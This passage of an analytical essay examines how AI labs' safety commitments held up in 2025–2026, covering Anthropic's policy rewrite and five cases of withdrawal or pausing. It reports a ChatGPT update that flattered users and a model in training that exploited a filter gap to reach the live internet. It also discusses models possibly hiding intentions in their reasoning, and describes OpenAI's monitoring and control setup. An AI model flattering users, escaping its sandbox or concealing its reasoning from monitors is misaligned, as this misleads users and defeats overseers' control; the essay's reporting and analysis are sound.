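The last row covers the case where none of Anthropic's conditions for delay applies, which is also when commercial pressure to release would be strongest. The first row closely resembles what Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. After two and a half years of rules based on a model's dangers, the company had returned to a condition that depended partly on its rivals.

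Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. If one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strongest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider "heightened competition" was another factor.

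Testing had also turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe. But passing doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

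This problem undermines any fixed threshold, because a lab can't say with confidence whether a model has crossed it. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise to pause, since a lab that is unsure whether its model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic says it did in such cases. The change rests on the argument about competition, and Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

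Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document, and the 2023 text did include a procedure for changing it with board approval. But the critics are right about the substance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, also describes the original as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. The 2023 footnote had already ruled out a dangerous rival as an excuse. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, but that procedure allowed it to remove a promise people had relied on.

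There is no sign that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid holding back Claude Opus 4.6, then its latest model, although the timing invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, which was one of the old policy's thresholds. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but still published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, much as the old policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

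The new version required more openness. Anthropic would publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases, and publicly grade itself against a list of safety goals. Such reports can embarrass a company into improving, but they do not oblige it to withhold anything.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not list. This statement of intent is weaker than the promise it replaced.

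The July version also changed the definition of a highly capable model again. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model would not meet the pace test if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its promises to delay depend on this definition, so each revision changes when they apply.

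### Five later decisions

Labs' decisions are better evidence of whether their caution lasted than the promises in their frameworks. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, a lab withdrew a model, restricted access to one, or stopped work toward a release.

| Decision | Trigger | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Complaints that ChatGPT flattered users | The update was fully public for about three days before OpenAI began removing it | OpenAI restored the previous version |
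| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Open-ended | Anthropic set no end date, and wanted better safeguards before releasing similar models widely |
| US government makes Anthropic withdraw two models, June 2026 | An order under export controls | 12 June to 1 July | The models returned after 19 days |
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced in August 2026 | A security breach and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring, though the largest planned run stayed on hold |
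| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | A repair and further security tests |

### GPT-4o and the flattery that no threshold covered

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its revised framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised poor ideas and encouraged their anger or doubts. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

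On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. The update had done well in automatic tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

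The Preparedness Framework didn't help with ChatGPT's excessive praise, because it covered only severe harms such as biological weapons. Yet flattery can hurt a user in a mental health crisis, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Meta's data from BlenderBot 3 had already shown that users' ratings are a poor guide to a chatbot's behaviour.

OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, but doing so shows little about restraint under competition. ChatGPT stayed online with the earlier version of the model, so OpenAI gave up almost nothing. Keeping the update would probably have hurt the company more.

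### Claude Mythos Preview and limited sales

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software. It reasoned that they could use the model to repair security flaws before attackers had anything comparable. They received free credits at first and would then pay for access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

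Anthropic made this decision using the freedom to hold back that it had spelled out five days earlier, not because its written policy required it. The policy's thresholds then covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but had no separate entry for hacking. The case shows that a lab can be more cautious than its rules require, so outsiders can't predict its caution from the rules.

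Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for a specific reason that didn't depend on a rival's behaviour. But it was still selling the model to some of the world's richest companies, and news of a model too dangerous for ordinary customers is also good publicity. This case is closer to OpenAI's paid access to GPT-3 than to Google's refusal to release Meena. It is best described as selling limited access, with some restraint in the choice of customers.

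### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses applied to development and affected release only by delaying it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed this to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability.

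During the pause, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems for investigation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

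The investigators rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune (2026) noted doesn't always reflect the real reasons for its behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. This makes the reasoning more reliable as evidence, but it can still mislead investigators.

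The August pause is probably the best example here of restraint under competition. No government had ordered it, and OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, a major competitor, kept going and said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The written framework probably mattered too, because it required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

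The pause's significance is easy to overstate, because it lasted only two weeks, was partly a response to OpenAI's own failure, and was announced only after it ended. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, the highest in the framework, and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI did release Astra, so in practice the threshold set conditions for the model's release but did not prevent it.

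The second pause began after a model in training reached a public chatbot service on 20 September, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found and used a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, included the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models.

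While the pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having people attack the system again. This condition was much clearer than Microsoft's promise to bring Tay back once it could better anticipate malicious users, though OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met it. OpenAI resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer allow frontier models online during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further checks before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

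The September pause mainly shows a lab correcting a fault, since OpenAI would have had to stop the affected run in any case. It showed restraint by stopping the other work as well, at a time when every week mattered in its competition with other labs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, so it had not yet bound itself to this standard either.

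### The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October 2026, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but its length is not a measure of Anthropic's caution, because the company had already decided that these models were fit for release. Its written policy let it weigh the drawbacks of a delay, consider its competitors, and change the policy if the drawbacks were too great. It had no such choice about the order, much as Scatter Lab could not negotiate the requirements of South Korea's privacy law.

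A government can also make mistakes or act for reasons other than safety, so a compulsory withdrawal isn't necessarily wise. The June executive order on AI said that the government's early access to new models was voluntary and that no license was required. But Lawfare judged that the result was a licensing system in practice, in which a company could follow its own release rules and still lose permission to sell its model.
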